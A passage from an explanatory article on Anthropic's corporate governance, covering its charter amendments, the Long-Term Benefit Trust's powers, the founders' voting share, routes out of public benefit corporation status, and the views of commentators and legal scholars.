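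Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, obtained the charter from Delaware in 2024 to find out what these provisions were. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an amendment that changed the Trust needed the approval of at least 75% of the board and a special level of stockholder support, which the charter called the "Transfer Approval Threshold". On a board of seven, six directors would have had to agree, including at least three of the Trust's four. Stein-Perlman thought this would protect the Trust well from charter amendments once it elected most of the board.

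That board requirement applied to changes in the Trust, but not necessarily to deleting the stated benefit, for which a simple majority of directors might have been enough.

Stein-Perlman still had doubts about the trust agreement, a separate document that Anthropic had not published. He expected most of the stockholders' power over the Trust to come from that agreement, including their power to "enforce" its terms. Even if the charter fully protected the Trust's share, the agreement could let stockholders change what the trustees had to do with it.

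By October 2026 Anthropic had amended its charter again, and loops found nothing in it that let other stockholders override the Trust. The company could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only with the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. The writer concluded that any way to dismantle the Trust against its will must be in the trust agreement, and correctly expected Anthropic to change its structure again for the offering. The October charter also entitled the Trust to advance notice of some major events, such as a transfer of most of the shares or of a sufficiently capable AI model. This gives the Trust time to act through its directors but no power to block the event itself.

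The exhibits to the October filing made the trust agreement public. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The earlier finding by loops is consistent with this because it concerned a charter that predated the founders' and employees' special classes.

If Mowshowitz is right, the founders have a longer route out of PBC status that doesn't require winning over a Trust-elected director. They would first need enough employee support to remove the Trust's power to choose a majority of the board. They could then use their 50.1% to elect directors who favoured an exit and, once those directors proposed it, to approve it. Under the default rule, the main obstacle would be getting employees to agree to the first step, and some might agree because they disliked the trustees, without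 intending to end the company's mission.

### The stated benefit has already changed once

Anthropic's earliest known charter, from 2021, committed it to developing advanced AI responsibly for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later charters replaced this with humanity's "long term benefit", as the software developer Willison (2026) noticed when comparing the copies Stein-Perlman obtained.

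The change is small, and it is hard to say whether it weakened the commitment. Neither version gives outsiders anything to measure. The new wording better supports directors who want to hold back a profitable model because of harms that might take years to appear. But the old wording named three kinds of improvement, while the new wording refers to humanity's long-term benefit, which directors could claim for almost any strategy.

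Under Delaware's old rule, even this edit would have needed approval from two-thirds of the voting stock. Anthropic made the edit after the repeal, when the statute required at most a majority. The edit attracted little attention because the company was private, and the public can compare the two versions largely because someone ordered the documents from the state. If Anthropic were listed, it would have to explain a similar proposal to its stockholders beforehand.

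An exit vote also protects less when the public benefit is vague. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it is benefiting society (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, ABC News, 2026). Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit costs money. She wondered whether competition, including from Chinese models with fewer restrictions, would lead companies such as Anthropic to loosen their safeguards, a step that would not require a charter amendment.

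PBC status would matter more if someone tried to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter, whose directors could not reject a very high offer merely because they distrusted the buyer. Anthropic's directors could weigh such doubts against the price. They would lose much of that freedom if the company stopped being a PBC, although the founders could still vote against a merger.

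### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' doubts

Anthropic's case for the structure starts from externalities, the costs and benefits that a company's business has for people who never dealt with it. Customers and suppliers can bargain over how a company treats them, but the general public cannot. The company argued in 2023 that AI might create larger externalities than any earlier technology, including threats to humanity, and that laws had not yet adapted.

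In Anthropic's view, PBC status addressed only part of this problem. It allowed directors to consider the public, but stockholders alone could still elect, remove and sue them, so directors had good reason to put stockholders first. The company therefore created the Trust as "a different kind of stockholder", whose legal purpose matches the company's. Anthropic expected the trustees to focus on rare decisions with very high stakes, such as whether the company tests a new model carefully or rushes to release it first.

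That reasoning supports the Trust better than it supports the founders' share, which came three years later. Anthropic argues that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It can point to decisions they made at some commercial cost. Ya Libnan reports that, in the filing, the company says it chose not to develop image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. The company also restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. These choices are evidence of how the founders have behaved so far, but their 50.1% vote would be just as strong if their priorities changed.

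Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, with the Trust taking over only after enough of them leave. He also doubts that the Trust is the right successor, since it looks to him like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its membership partly supports his view. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems under human control. The four trustees in office in October 2026 came from global health, national security, central banking and physics.

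Expertise in AI safety might matter little in a vote on PBC status, which is mainly a question of law and loyalty. A former Federal Reserve chairman such as Ben Bernanke can see what the company would be giving up at least as well as a safety researcher can. The trustees' backgrounds matter more to whether Anthropic pursues its public benefit while it remains a PBC. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down both the dangers of AI and how much the company would sacrifice for safety.

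Investors have the opposite worry, that the mission will override their interests. In an article on Fried and Reiter's paper, Fortune (2026) counted Anthropic as one of only three companies that had ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors. The other two, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, both had serious crises. Anthropic warned in its filing that decisions made under its structure "may conflict with short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests". An investor who found such a decision too costly and wanted Anthropic to give up PBC status would have to persuade both the founders and a majority of the board, so selling the shares would be easier.
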